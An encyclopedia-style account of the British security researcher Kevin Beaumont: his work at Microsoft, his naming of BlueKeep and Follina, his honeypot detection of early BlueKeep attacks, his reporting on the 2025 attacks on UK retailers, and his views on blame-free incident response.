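# Kevin Beaumont: career and work of a British security researcher

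## Career in incident response and threat intelligence

Kevin Beaumont is a British cybersecurity practitioner who has run security operations centres and worked for Microsoft as a threat intelligence analyst. For years he has written about the attacks he observes, both on the DoublePulsar blog and on social media under the handle GossiTheDog. News reports usually introduce him as the person who named BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop service of older Windows versions. In 2019, his decoy machines detected attackers exploiting the flaw.

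Practitioners listen to Beaumont partly because he has done the job he writes about, and partly because his observations have helped other people's investigations, such as those into a series of attacks on email servers in 2021.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and intelligence

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or technique for using it. A patch is the software maker's fix. Each organisation has to install the patch on its own machines, so a flaw can stay open for months after the maker has fixed it. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. BlueKeep's is CVE-2019-0708.

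In 2021, attackers exploited ProxyShell, a set of three vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft's May security update fixed all three. In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA was still urging organisations to install it, SC Magazine reported in *Security researchers seeing mass exploitation of Exchange servers using ProxyShell*. Beaumont's honeypot, a decoy computer exposed to the internet to observe attacks, recorded exploitation from an IP address that also appeared in a separate report by the security company Symantec.

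Another of Beaumont's observations helped investigators of a real break-in. *BlackByte ransomware*, published by the security company Red Canary, describes an intrusion in the autumn of 2021 in which no log showed the address from which the attacker first got in. Investigators did see a connection from one address, 185.93.6.31, at a later stage. About a month earlier, Beaumont had seen someone use that address to exploit ProxyShell and plant web shells, small scripts through which an attacker can run commands on a server. From this circumstantial evidence, Red Canary's investigators judged that the first break-in had probably come from the same address.

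Beaumont contributed threat intelligence there, which involves collecting and analysing evidence about attackers, their tools and their targets. Microsoft presents threat intelligence as a way to find the "why" behind attackers' activity, but the useful finding in this case was where the activity came from.

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, turns such findings into alerts. Red Canary's investigators proposed an alert that triggers whenever Exchange's mailbox replication service writes a file ending in .aspx, a type of web page that this service should not normally create. Attackers can change addresses in minutes but need more work to change their method, so this kind of alert stays useful longer than a list of bad addresses.

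### Employers and roles

The public record of Beaumont's jobs is thin before 2019 and thin again after Microsoft.

- Before March 2020: he had run large SOCs, according to HITB's *Guy who named 'BlueKeep' Windows flaw joins Microsoft Threat Protection*, an article on the news site of the Hack in the Box security conference. Ann Johnson, a Microsoft executive, in *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, also introduced him by his experience of running SOCs. Neither account names the organisations or gives years.
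- 5 November 2019: Dylan Bushell-Embling (2019), in *BlueKeep exploit found in the wild*, called him "OpenSecurity.global's Beaumont". The article gives no job title, so this may have been an affiliation rather than employment.
- 2 to 4 March 2020: Beaumont posted on Twitter about his recruitment by Microsoft, and HITB carried the news two days later. He was joining Microsoft Threat Protection, the part of the company responsible for Defender, its antivirus product.
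- At Microsoft: his title was Senior Threat Intelligence Analyst, according to HITB's *Ex-Microsoft security expert torches Windows' new 'Recall' feature*, which appeared in 2024, when he had already left.
- May 2026: his blog carries a notice that its opinions are not those of his employer, whom he does not name.

Beaumont certainly worked at Microsoft. Johnson, writing for the company, mentions that she interviewed him "before he joined Microsoft". How long he stayed is less clear. The Verge says he worked there "briefly" in 2020, while other accounts have him there into 2021. These could both be right if he left early in 2021, but there is no firm leaving date to confirm it. Red Canary's account of the 2021 intrusion calls him only a "security researcher". This fits a departure by that autumn but is weak evidence for it, because writers often leave out an employer.

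Some unconfirmed reports say he also worked at two British retail groups, the Co-op and Arcadia. Neither HITB nor Johnson names any earlier employer, and Beaumont tends to write about "jobs" and "orgs" without saying which. The claim that he ran SOCs is better supported, since Microsoft hired him and one of its executives repeated it, but outsiders have only general descriptions of how large those teams were and how long he served.

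### Why he joined a company he had criticised

His move drew attention because he had been, in phrases HITB quoted, "largely suspect" of security vendors and "occasionally critical of Microsoft". But he already used Microsoft's Sentinel, which collects logs from many systems and searches them for signs of attack, to monitor his BlueKeep honeypot. Microsoft had also credited him and Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who halted the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, with helping it catch the first attempts to exploit BlueKeep. Beaumont said on Twitter that a talk by Jessica Payne, a security specialist at Microsoft, had won him over.

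He described the decision as putting his "career where my mouth is". According to WinBuzzer, his reasoning was that the security industry was at a stage comparable to black-and-white television. He thought criminals could bring down major organisations with fairly simple tools, and that they chose "what works" over the cleverest way in. He argued that Microsoft Threat Protection could help organisations "spot commonalities between attacks" and protect them "through the stack", meaning across the layers of a computer system.

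The argument depends on attackers reusing whatever works, because knowing how one victim was attacked would do little to protect the next if every attack were ingenious and different. If attackers do reuse a method, a company that sees many attacks can recognise it even when it looks like an isolated oddity to each victim. A maker of operating systems, email services and antivirus software can then act in several places at once, for instance by blocking both a malicious message and the program it tries to install.

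The ProxyShell attacks support the first half of Beaumont's claim. Attackers were getting into servers through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, and the same addresses recurred. The second half is harder to judge because Beaumont was a new recruit describing his employer's product, which he considered a leader in preventing attacks, and he offered no measurements. In the ProxyShell cases, one man's honeypot and the work of Symantec and Red Canary revealed the links between attacks. Pooling evidence clearly helps, but it is unclear whether it has to happen inside a company of Microsoft's size.

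In a 2025 DoublePulsar post, *DragonForce Ransomware Cartel attacks on UK high street retailers*, Beaumont repeated his 2020 diagnosis that most organisations lack the foundations to worry about exotic threats. The attackers he described pretended to be employees. Once inside, they used the victim's own tools, including Microsoft Teams and the search function in Office, to find internal documents.

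### What he later wrote about Microsoft

After leaving Microsoft, Beaumont both criticized and praised the company. In May 2024, he attacked Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots, in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He asked in the piece whether he was "the former employee who hates Microsoft", answered no, and pointed to a post from the same month in which he had praised the company's decision to put security first. He also rejected the idea that Microsoft is a big, evil company, writing that it employs very smart people who sometimes make mistakes and that what matters is what they do once they know about them.

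Two years later he drew on his time there to make a harsher argument. Someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse had been publishing zero-day exploits for Microsoft products, meaning exploits for vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not yet patched. One of them defeated the default set-up of BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption. Microsoft responded with a blog post on coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and giving the maker time to fix it. In *Microsoft's stance on zero day exploits is a dumpster fire* (2026), Beaumont read that post as calling the publication of such exploits "criminal activity".

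Beaumont did not much like what Nightmare Eclipse was doing, but his complaint was about GitHub's consistency. He wrote that the code-sharing site, which Microsoft owns, had a policy of not removing zero-day exploits "while I worked there", and that it still hosts exploits for competitors' products. Removing only exploits for Microsoft products would turn a neutral rule into one that protects GitHub's owner. He also noted that in 2019, before he joined, a researcher known as SandboxEscaper published zero-day exploits for Microsoft products, and that Microsoft then hired her. He wrote that she "did good work".

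Some of these recollections are easier to check than others. A hosting policy is a public document, and Beaumont says the company made such hirings "very publicly". He also claims that Microsoft bought exploits for its own products from brokers, and that for years it knowingly employed someone who talked openly about selling exploits to Russia and Iran. He names neither the brokers nor the employee, and those two claims rest on his word.

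### Running a response team, and the cost of blame

Johnson interviewed Beaumont before he joined Microsoft, so he spoke as an outsider who had run such teams. She credits that experience with giving him insight into attackers' tactics and "how to create effective cyber teams". They discussed ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data for payment, and how it has helped make computer crime profitable. They also discussed how an organisation can reconstruct an attack, monitor its logs and recover afterwards, according to The CyberWire's *Peak, Plateau or Plummet?*, the producers' outline of the episode.

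Logs are incomplete, however. They may show that a computer contacted a malicious site at 10:14, but are less likely to show which password the employee typed into the page, or that a caller claiming to be from the IT department had rung five minutes earlier. Responders learn these details by asking people. In March 2025, Beaumont explained what happens when people are afraid to answer, in a thread on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers.

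Beaumont compared two of his jobs. At the first employer, which fired people over incidents, nobody would admit to clicking on anything, doing anything or talking to anybody. He wrote that his team therefore could not manage security incidents, because "human intelligence about what happened is good intelligence". At the second, almost everybody admitted what had happened, which made incidents much easier to handle. Because no user took the blame, the organisation "fixed" its architecture instead.

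In this account, punishing employees who click on phishing links does harm after the click because it makes silence their safest course. An employee who has just typed a password into a false login page has the most useful information about the incident, but it becomes less useful by the hour as the attacker moves on to other machines. If the employee doesn't report it, responders have to find the starting point from logs alone, if the right logs exist, and they may restore a system without knowing how the attacker entered it. The organisation also loses the chance to ask why one click was enough to let the attacker in.

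Beaumont argues that the number of clicks can never get low enough, even if fear of the harsher policy makes people more careful. He pointed out that whole departments open links and documents from strangers as part of their work, as does almost every manager who reads job applications. If each of 1,000 employees has only a 1 percent chance of clicking on a given message, independently of the others, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. Beaumont concluded that if security depends on nobody clicking, the security and IT staff have failed at their own jobs.

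His low opinion of phishing training follows from this. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malware, and many companies pay for simulated attacks that record which employees fall for them. Beaumont called the industry's products "almost all complete garbage". He had seen organisations spend more than $100,000 a year on such services and then receive no reports of MFA bombing, in which an attacker who already has a password repeatedly sends login approval requests until the user accepts one, because staff did not know how to report it or that they should. He would rather organisations taught people, as part of their internal culture, that attackers will target them and how to raise the alarm.

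His comparison is still an anecdote about two unnamed employers. They may have differed in size, staff or technical defences as well as in how they treated mistakes, and he doesn't say how many incidents each had or how long they took to resolve. Some replies to Beaumont's thread support his view. One participant recalled a talk about an organisation that had extended its no-blame approach from safety incidents to security and scrapped its fake phishing campaigns. According to the reply, which gave no figures, staff began to report problems early and security measurably improved. Another participant had seen a chief information officer introduce punishment at an organisation that had started with education. The head of operations, who had backed the change, later clicked on a phishing message and faced no consequences. People who answer a post against phishing training are likely to share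 its author's view, so the replies are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how common it is.

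## The DoublePulsar blog, the GossiTheDog handle and the Cyberplace server

Beaumont posts short observations on social media while an incident is still unfolding, then writes an article for the DoublePulsar blog once he has something useful to tell defenders. People who reply to the posts sometimes have evidence that he lacks, so he can correct himself before the article appears.

### The blog and the handle

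The blog shares its name with DoublePulsar, a US National Security Agency (NSA) backdoor, which is a hidden program through which an intruder can load more software onto a computer. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it and many other tools on 14 April 2017, according to Check Point Research (2017). More than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries carried DoublePulsar before the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017, and Check Point's researchers wrote that these infections paved the way for the outbreak. WannaCry hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard. According to *Paper: EternalBlue* (Grooten, 2018), WannaCry spread largely through EternalBlue, an NSA exploit from the same leak. Microsoft had fixed some of the leaked flaws a month before the leak, but many users had been unable to update.

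The blog probably took the name DoublePulsar no earlier than April 2017, when the leak made the name public. Its exact starting date is unconfirmed. Reporters knew of him before the leak. Krebs on Security, the news site of the American journalist Brian Krebs, has tagged stories with Beaumont's name since November 2016. In the first, Krebs examined reports that a network of hijacked devices had knocked Liberia offline and found no sign of a nationwide outage. The most recent, from September 2025, covers the hijacking of 18 popular JavaScript code packages.

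Beaumont's articles deal mostly with flaws in Microsoft products and with attacks in progress. Topics in spring 2025 included the revised version of Recall, the break-ins at British retailers and a faulty Windows fix. Microsoft had tried to repair a flaw involving symbolic links, which redirect a program from one file or folder to another. The fix created a new flaw that let users without administrator rights stop security updates from installing.

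Beaumont used the handle GossiTheDog on Twitter and still uses it on Mastodon. On Bluesky, he posts under his own name and mentions GossiTheDog as his handle "before Elon ruined everything", a reference to Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022. He doesn't explain where the handle comes from on either profile. On both, he calls himself a "cybersecurity weather person". On his Mastodon profile, he warns that he will never receive direct messages sent there and gives a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

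### From a first post to an article

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Beaumont named the file responsible in an early post and predicted worldwide outages. He said he did not yet know whether the file was malicious or just badly written, and was getting a copy to find out. He asked anyone else who was checking to let him know.

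Replies to Beaumont's posts can quickly widen an investigation. In March 2024, after the discovery of a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, people replying to him pooled what they knew about which versions of Linux contained the backdoor. One of them pointed to the change log of Debian, a widely used version, which showed that the code had reached Debian's test releases and that the maintainers had apparently already removed it. The same person thought that no official release contained it.

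His work on Recall in 2024 followed a similar pattern. Beaumont corrected a podcast on the access rights an attacker would need, then linked to a full article. Readers can watch and judge this process, which is an advantage over a finished report. But many people see only the first post and may never see a later correction.

### The attacks on British retailers

This way of working served Beaumont well in most of his reporting on the 2025 retail attacks, but he got one important number wrong. Criminals using the name DragonForce had broken into Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op Group, a member-owned supermarket business, and said they had also tried to hack Harrods. On 2 May, Beaumont posted that the intruders had taken Co-op customers' home addresses, which the company confirmed later that month. In a Bluesky post linking to his DoublePulsar article, he described the theft of a "20m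 Co-op Group customer database" and added that the company "didn't tell anybody".

The Co-op had assured the public that there was "no evidence that customer data was compromised", but admitted otherwise after the hackers contacted the BBC. The hackers said they had the private information of 20 million people who had signed up to the membership scheme, a number the Co-op would not confirm. On 16 July its chief executive, Shirine Khoury-Haq, said they had copied the details of all 6.5 million members (Whittaker, 2025, *UK retail giant Co-op confirms hackers stole all 6.5 million customer records*).

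If both numbers count the same thing, Beaumont's was about three times too high. They may not: this is only a guess, but people who had "signed up" could include former members, while Khoury-Haq was speaking of the membership itself. *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses*, published at the end of September by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, still described the higher figure as a claim that the Co-op had not confirmed. The BBC had also attributed it to the criminals, whereas Beaumont's summary presented it as a fact. The attribution mattered because extortionists have good reason to exaggerate what they hold.

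Beaumont drew much of his other information from public sources. The Co-op usually advertises hundreds of jobs, but during the attack he counted 17 vacancies, then five. When 27 new ones appeared by midday one day, he concluded that the company had paused recruitment for two weeks and was hiring again. He noticed that M&S's remote access equipment was still offline after three weeks, which he thought was a good way to keep attackers out. He followed the trade press and local newspapers for reports of empty shelves, and disputed a Co-op statement to ITV News that its shops had restocked.

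Such signs can show that a company is in trouble but not what the attackers took. Beaumont evidently had other sources for that, which he did not name. On 9 May he wrote that M&S had lost a significant amount of customer and staff data. Readers could not check this at the time, but the company confirmed a theft within days and later told its staff that their data was affected. During the same weeks he criticised ITV News for giving no source when it linked the break-ins to SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number.

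Beaumont had worked at the Co-op himself, which he disclosed in passing. In mid-May he recalled on Mastodon that "while I was at Co-op" he had taken part in a rehearsal of a ransomware attack on the tills. The outcome was "a business ending event", because the shops could not take payments for a long time. He told the story to explain why the Co-op had been right to shut down its own systems early, and gave no job title or dates. The post came about two weeks after his first claims about the stolen data, and his Bluesky summary had not mentioned his time there. Working at the Co-op had taught him how the company operated, but it could also have left him with loyalties or grievances, so readers had reason to want the disclosure sooner.

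Later accounts support his view of the shutdown. Whittaker reported that the Co-op disconnected its network before the hackers could lock its systems with ransomware. A Co-op witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the company keeps its shops and payments on separate parts of the network, which the attack did not touch. That separation may have made the disaster in Beaumont's rehearsal less likely in 2025 than when he worked there.

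The attackers had persuaded IT helpdesks to give them access to multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password. In his DoublePulsar article, Beaumont urged defenders to read two CISA guides on LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider, groups that had used similar methods against large companies. He did not blame Scattered Spider for the attacks, because he thought people used the name for too many unrelated criminals.

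He called the attackers "Advanced Persistent Teenagers", a joke on "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and patient groups that often work for governments. On 10 July, British police arrested four suspects aged 17 to 20, according to ThaiCERT. Their ages fit his description, though arrests do not prove guilt. The Co-op witness in Parliament called the attack "sophisticated". Both descriptions can be true, since a complicated intrusion can start with a simple phone call to a helpdesk.

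### Follina and HiveNightmare

BlueKeep is the best-known flaw that Beaumont named. He also named Follina, in May 2022, after the research group nao_sec found an odd Word document uploaded from an address in Belarus. Beaumont noticed that a sample's file name contained 0438, the area code of Follina, a small Italian town northwest of Venice. Graham Cluley's *Follina. Unpatched Microsoft Office zero-day vulnerability exploited in the wild* gives this origin, and Henriquez (2022), in *Microsoft Office zero day vulnerability discovered*, also credits Beaumont with the name.

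When a victim opened such a document, it used a Windows diagnostic tool to run the attacker's commands in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. Turning off macros, the small programs inside Office files that attackers often abuse, did not stop the attack. In some cases, previewing the file was enough to trigger it. Beaumont reported that the attack worked on fully updated versions of Office. Microsoft had apparently closed an earlier report of the problem after nine days, saying it was not a security issue.

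Beaumont certainly publicised HiveNightmare, a Windows flaw from July 2021, but he may not have named it. In acknowledgements written for the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that publishes advisories on vulnerabilities, Dormann credited Jonas Lyk with disclosing the flaw and Benjamin Delpy with supplying further details. Dormann listed Beaumont's blog article only as a reference. The name comes from "hives", Microsoft's word for the files that hold the Windows registry, a database of settings and some secrets. The flaw let ordinary users read hives that should have been closed to them, including SAM, which holds scrambled versions of users' passwords. Ducklin explains the name in *Windows “HiveNightmare” bug could leak passwords* but credits nobody with it.

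He also published code on GitHub that demonstrated the flaw. The Stack quoted him as saying that he had written a second version, which automated the remaining steps and gave the user SYSTEM rights, the highest level of control on a Windows machine. He withheld that version "for now" because it made an attack too easy.

### Arguments over names and speed

On the evening of 30 May 2022, Follina had no CVE number. Ducklin (2022), in *Mysterious “Follina” zero-day hole in Office*, called the name "entirely arbitrary" but expected it to become a useful search term. An administrator looking for a temporary defence that night could search for it more easily than for a description such as "the Word flaw that uses the diagnostic tool". Microsoft soon assigned the number CVE-2022-30190, but people kept using the name. A name is less useful when a flaw has more than one. HiveNightmare was also called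 SeriousSAM, so anyone searching for just one of those names could miss advice published under the other.

Critics of this practice worry that a memorable name makes a flaw sound worse than it is. A flaw's danger depends on what an attacker needs and what the attack achieves, and neither a name nor a CVE number measures that. HiveNightmare sounds more frightening than Follina, but an attacker had to be able to run programs on the computer already to use it, while Follina could give a stranger that ability through a document. Even so, the hosts of the podcast Cyber Threat Perspective told listeners that "the sky IS NOT falling" over Follina. They objected to panic, but they considered the flaw important and thought that similar weaknesses probably existed in the same under-researched part of Windows. They linked to Beaumont's article as a resource.

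Fast publication could also help attackers, but some were already exploiting Follina. When Microsoft released its fix in June 2022, Krebs on Security reported that attackers had been using the flaw for at least two months. Not publishing in late May would have left defenders uninformed while those attacks continued. Publicity also reached other criminals, and some may have copied the method before the fix arrived, but there is no count of such cases to compare with the number of organisations that protected themselves in time.

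HiveNightmare is a harder case because Beaumont released working code, which saves an attacker more effort than a description does. Lyk had already made the flaw public, and Beaumont limited what his code added by withholding an easier version. This was a weak safeguard, because if Beaumont could automate the last steps, competent criminals could too. He joked that he had not written any C++ code since 1999 and was terrible at it, which also warned defenders that the flaw was easy to use. The security company Orange Cyberdefense rated its own alert to clients at level four out of five.

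### The Cyberplace server

Beaumont's Mastodon account is on cyberplace.social, one of the network's many servers, or instances. Each server has its own users and rules, but they exchange posts through a shared protocol called ActivityPub, so people with accounts on other servers can follow Beaumont and reply to him.

Each instance needs an administrator, who may be one person or a small organisation. Administrators pay for the hosting and the domain name, keep the software running and deal with abuse, usually with the help of moderators. They can also read the data stored on the server, including users' posts, as mastodon.help explains. This is one good reason for a confidential source to contact Beaumont through Signal. Losing the domain name can end an instance. In 2024, Beaumont reported that queer.af had shut down because the Taliban, who control Afghanistan's .af addresses, had taken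 away its domain name.

Beaumont has an account on cyberplace.social, but it is unconfirmed whether he administers the server, and its public description names no administrator. Its founding date and purpose are also unclear. Many security specialists moved to Mastodon in November 2022, and DomainTools' *The Move To Mastodon* (2022) reported that most of "Infosec Twitter" had adopted it by 22 November. An early list of security accounts by the company SentinelOne places Beaumont on infosec.exchange, a different Mastodon server, so cyberplace.social was probably not his first.

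The server's description lists "cybersecurity, fandom, video games, technology, dog photos and most importantly, you". It had 961 active users in April 2025, the latest figure available. Mastodon counts users as active if they have used the server in the past 30 days, so the number of registered accounts may be much higher. The figure is also a poor measure of Beaumont's audience, because his followers can be on any server.

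Gary Parker, a cyberplace.social user, worried that popular servers become too expensive for their owners, who must pay for storage and traffic even though the software is free. Part of the cost comes from storing copies of the pictures and videos that users receive from other servers. Parker suggested limiting the number of users or shrinking the media files. People who replied proposed deleting posts after six months, closing a server to newcomers once the burden grew too large, or sharing the bill among its users.

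## Naming BlueKeep and detecting the first attacks

Remote Desktop Services is the part of Windows that lets someone control a computer over a network. IT staff use it to manage servers, and outside suppliers use it to look after equipment at their customers' sites. It normally asks for a user name and password, but in older versions of Windows, a flaw known as CVE-2019-0708 let an attacker get in without either by sending a specially crafted request. The attacker could then install programs, read or delete data and create accounts with full rights, according to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2019).

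The attack needed neither a password nor a click from the user, so malware on one infected computer could find others with the same flaw and infect them automatically. Malware that spreads this way is called a worm. Microsoft had seen no attacks when it released its fix on 14 May 2019, but in *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) it called the flaw "wormable" and warned of another WannaCry.

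The fix covered Windows 7, Server 2008 and Server 2008 R2, which Microsoft still supported. *CVE-2019-0708* (2019), by the security company Tenable, also listed updates for Windows XP, Vista and Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Windows 8 and 10 did not have the flaw. Microsoft took what it called the "unusual step" of patching unsupported systems because of the risk of a worm, but still advised their owners to upgrade. A worm that infected one old XP machine could spread from it to every other vulnerable computer on the network.

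At the end of May, Microsoft issued a second warning, *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019). It said it was confident that an exploit existed and cited reports of nearly one million vulnerable computers connected directly to the internet. In August, Microsoft's *Protect against BlueKeep* (2019) noted that an earlier worm had appeared about two months after the relevant patch in 2008, and WannaCry 59 days after its patch in 2017. BlueKeep had by then gone 86 days without a worm, and Microsoft wrote that the timing was hard to predict.

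### Credit for the flaw and for its name

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which thanked it in the official advisory. Beaumont named the flaw but did not claim to have discovered it. In his own account, quoted at length in Security Boulevard's *BlueKeep Panic as RCE RDP Exploit Floods the Net* (2019), he called it a vulnerability "I nicknamed BlueKeep". Dark Reading's *First Bluekeep Exploit Found in the Wild* (2019) wrongly called him the researcher "who discovered Bluekeep", and ITPro's *First mass BlueKeep exploitation spotted in the wild* contains the same error.

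Beaumont announced the name on Twitter on the day of the fix. In the post, which Tenable reproduced, he wrote that the flaw was "about as secure as the Red Keep in Game of Thrones", the royal castle in the television series. He added that exploiting it often led to a blue screen of death, the error screen Windows shows when it crashes. In November he wrote that a worm would bring about the "Red Keep" moment, so the name now referred to destruction as well as poor defences. Blue screen crashes eventually alerted him to the attacks.

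### Eleven decoys

Beaumont built a worldwide network of honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, to detect exploitation of BlueKeep. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so almost any activity on one deserves a look, whereas thousands of normal logins can obscure an attack on an ordinary server. He called the network BluePot, although he used the name EternalPot in his first post about the crashes. The honeypots sent their records to Microsoft's Azure Sentinel through Sysmon, a tool that logs detailed activity on a Windows computer.

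Each decoy exposed only port 3389, the numbered channel that remote desktop connections use. This narrowed the possible causes of any trouble but did not prove that BlueKeep was responsible, because criminals also guess passwords through that port. Security Boulevard quoted a comment from an administrator who had seen a flood of failed logins under names such as "admin" and concluded, probably wrongly, that BlueKeep was the cause.

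For months the decoys recorded nothing of interest. Beaumont also kept in touch with threat intelligence and antivirus companies, and found it "eerily quiet". In *After months of worry, BlueKeep vulnerability is now being exploited*, Cluley quotes him as saying that advanced attackers might already be using the flaw undetected.

The first decoy crashed and restarted on 23 October, according to Beaumont. Bushell-Embling, writing for an Australian publication, gave the date as 24 October, and BornCity (2019) gave it as 22 or 23 October. Time zones could account for the difference. The crashes spread until only a decoy in Australia was still running normally, for reasons that remain unexplained. ZDNet reported that 10 of 11 machines had crashed, in an article Nexus Decode reposted as *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019).

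Beaumont did not notice the crashes for ten days. He told ZDNet that he had set up the decoys months before and forgotten about them. Tech Monitor (2019) reported that a problem with his bill for Azure's log service led him to look at the records on 2 November. By then the decoys had crashed 66 times, according to TechTarget's *First BlueKeep attacks in the wild may be dark portents* (2019). The decoys had recorded the attacks, but a honeypot gives early warning only if it sends an alert or someone is watching it.

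That day he posted that the honeypots had all started crashing and that they exposed only port 3389. He then began retrieving the crash logs. Some people at first thought the worm had arrived, as did iTnews in *Researchers spot BlueKeep worm hitting honeypots*. Beaumont posted the same day that he didn't think there was a worm, "or at least anything bad enough to care about", but that "generic exploitation" had certainly begun.

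### From the crash data to Metasploit

Beaumont sent data from a crash to Marcus Hutchins at the security company Kryptos Logic, who had been among the first to build a working exploit for BlueKeep. The data was a crash dump, a copy of part of the computer's memory that Windows can save when it crashes. Hutchins searched it for blocks of memory belonging to the remote desktop driver. According to Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019), there should have been fewer than 100 blocks of a certain kind, but he found more than 19,000. Someone had flooded the memory with copies of the same data, a common technique in attacks on memory flaws.

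Those copies included attack code that matched a module for Metasploit, an open-source toolkit that security testers use to try out attacks. The code carried a disguised PowerShell command that fetched a series of further commands and finally a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's processor to earn digital money for the attacker. Kryptos Logic cautioned that the small size of the dump made the exact cause of the crash hard to establish. The matching code was much stronger evidence of an attempted BlueKeep attack than the crashes alone.

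Microsoft, where Beaumont did not yet work, investigated the crashes with him and Hutchins and confirmed that the Metasploit module had caused them. The security company Rapid7, which runs the Metasploit project with volunteers, had released the module on 6 September and asked other developers to help improve it. Rapid7 warned in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that the module would crash a computer if the user chose the wrong settings for the target.

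Sean Dillon, one of the module's developers, then found a more specific likely cause. Many of the target machines had a patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, and the exploit did not work properly with that patch installed. Dillon had not seen the problem because his test computer lacked the patch, according to SecurityWeek's *BlueKeep Attacks Crash Systems Due to Meltdown Patch*. The exploit runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer instead of one program. Dillon proposed a fix to make the module more reliable.

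When the exploit did not crash a computer, Microsoft saw it install the miner. Its researchers also found that malware from a mining campaign in September had contacted the same control server. They concluded that the same criminals were probably behind both campaigns and had added BlueKeep to methods they already used. Microsoft's software detected the miner on computers in France, Russia, Italy, Spain, Ukraine, Germany, Britain and many other countries, but these detections do not show how many of the computers the attackers had reached through BlueKeep.

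Publishing the Metasploit module helped both defenders and attackers. Tod Beardsley, Rapid7's research director, told TechTarget that defenders are usually happy when unskilled attackers borrow from Metasploit, because its code is familiar and easier to detect. Microsoft's experience supports this, since it had begun detecting the module's behaviour in early September, before anyone used it on Beaumont's decoys. But the attackers apparently lacked the skill to repair the exploit, so they probably could not have written one. Rapid7's release probably gave them a tool they would not otherwise have had.

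### Earlier signs

Niall Brady, who writes about Windows administration, had been running a honeypot since 8 June 2019. It was a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with every patch except the one for BlueKeep. It began crashing on 26 September, almost four weeks before Beaumont's first honeypot did. The crashes became more frequent in early October, with three on 10 October alone. Brady described them in *Why does my BlueKeep honeypot keep BSOD’ing?* (2019).

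Brady ran a crash analyser and found that the last five crashes had the same type of memory error and involved two remote desktop drivers. The timing also fits BlueKeep attacks. Microsoft recorded a rise in remote desktop service crashes from 10 to 100 a day, starting on 6 September, when Rapid7 released the module. Crashes from memory corruption began a similar rise on 9 October. But Brady also considered a shortage of memory as a cause, and asked whether a worm "or something else" was responsible. He did not have anyone match code from the machine's memory to an exploit, as Hutchins did for Beaumont.

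Brady may therefore have been the first to record a BlueKeep attack, without being able to identify it. Microsoft's counts suggest that use of the module began earlier still. They are not clear evidence of crime, because Rapid7 had invited people to test an unfinished exploit, and some of the September crashes may have come from testers trying it on their own machines. Microsoft published the figures only after Beaumont had raised the alarm.

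ZDNet knew of hackers who had already used BlueKeep successfully against chosen targets, and Hutchins told TechTarget that small-scale attacks had probably been going on since the exploit's release. Beaumont and Hutchins can claim the first public, confirmed detection of large-scale BlueKeep attacks, but not the first detection of any attack.

The decoys were also more likely to reveal failed attacks than successful ones. Microsoft warned that attackers could exploit BlueKeep without leaving obvious traces, so a more reliable exploit might have passed through the decoys without causing a crash that would alert Beaumont. He later added sensors, configuring some so that the exploit would run more stably, but by then there was little activity to detect. On 4 November he posted that all the BlueKeep activity he could see had stopped since he published his findings.

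This sudden stop leaves some doubt about how widely the group was attacking. Hutchins told TechTarget that the attackers were "indiscriminately hacking every vulnerable system they can". But according to Trend Micro's *Halloween Exploits Scare*, some of his tweets suggested that they had targeted specific honeypots. If they had, the honeypots' crash rate would be a poor guide to what was happening on ordinary computers. Microsoft's wider data make it unlikely that the attacks affected only honeypots.

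### The worm that did not come

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 machines in 150 countries and cost the National Health Service over $100 million, according to CyberScoop's *BlueKeep is back. For now, attackers are just using it for cryptomining*. The BlueKeep attackers seem to have scanned the internet for vulnerable machines and attacked them from a server. Unlike WannaCry, their malware did not spread from one computer to another. Beaumont called the cryptocurrency miner "frankly a bit lame" but predicted "this will get worse, later".

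The absence of a worm does not settle whether the warnings were exaggerated. Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition Infosec, told Wired that it might reflect the success of Microsoft's response, because more people patched each month. Other explanations do not depend on widespread patching. BlueKeep was difficult to exploit reliably, while WannaCry's makers had a working NSA exploit to copy. Hutchins suspected that the publicity had made criminals afraid to go first, and Craig Williams of Cisco's threat intelligence team told CyberScoop that a worm attracts unwanted police attention. If either was right, the warnings may have helped by deterring attackers, even where they failed to persuade owners to patch.

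Many owners still did not patch their computers. Estimates of the number of vulnerable computers on the internet were nearly a million in May, about 735,000 in August and more than 700,000 in November, though they came from different scanners and are only roughly comparable. Kopriva (2019) tested whether news of real attacks had more effect in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*. He tracked what share of the systems responding on port 3389 were vulnerable. That share had been falling more or less steadily for months, and the news in early November did not noticeably speed up the decline. His data ended about a week after the news broke, too soon to capture organisations that test patches before installing them.

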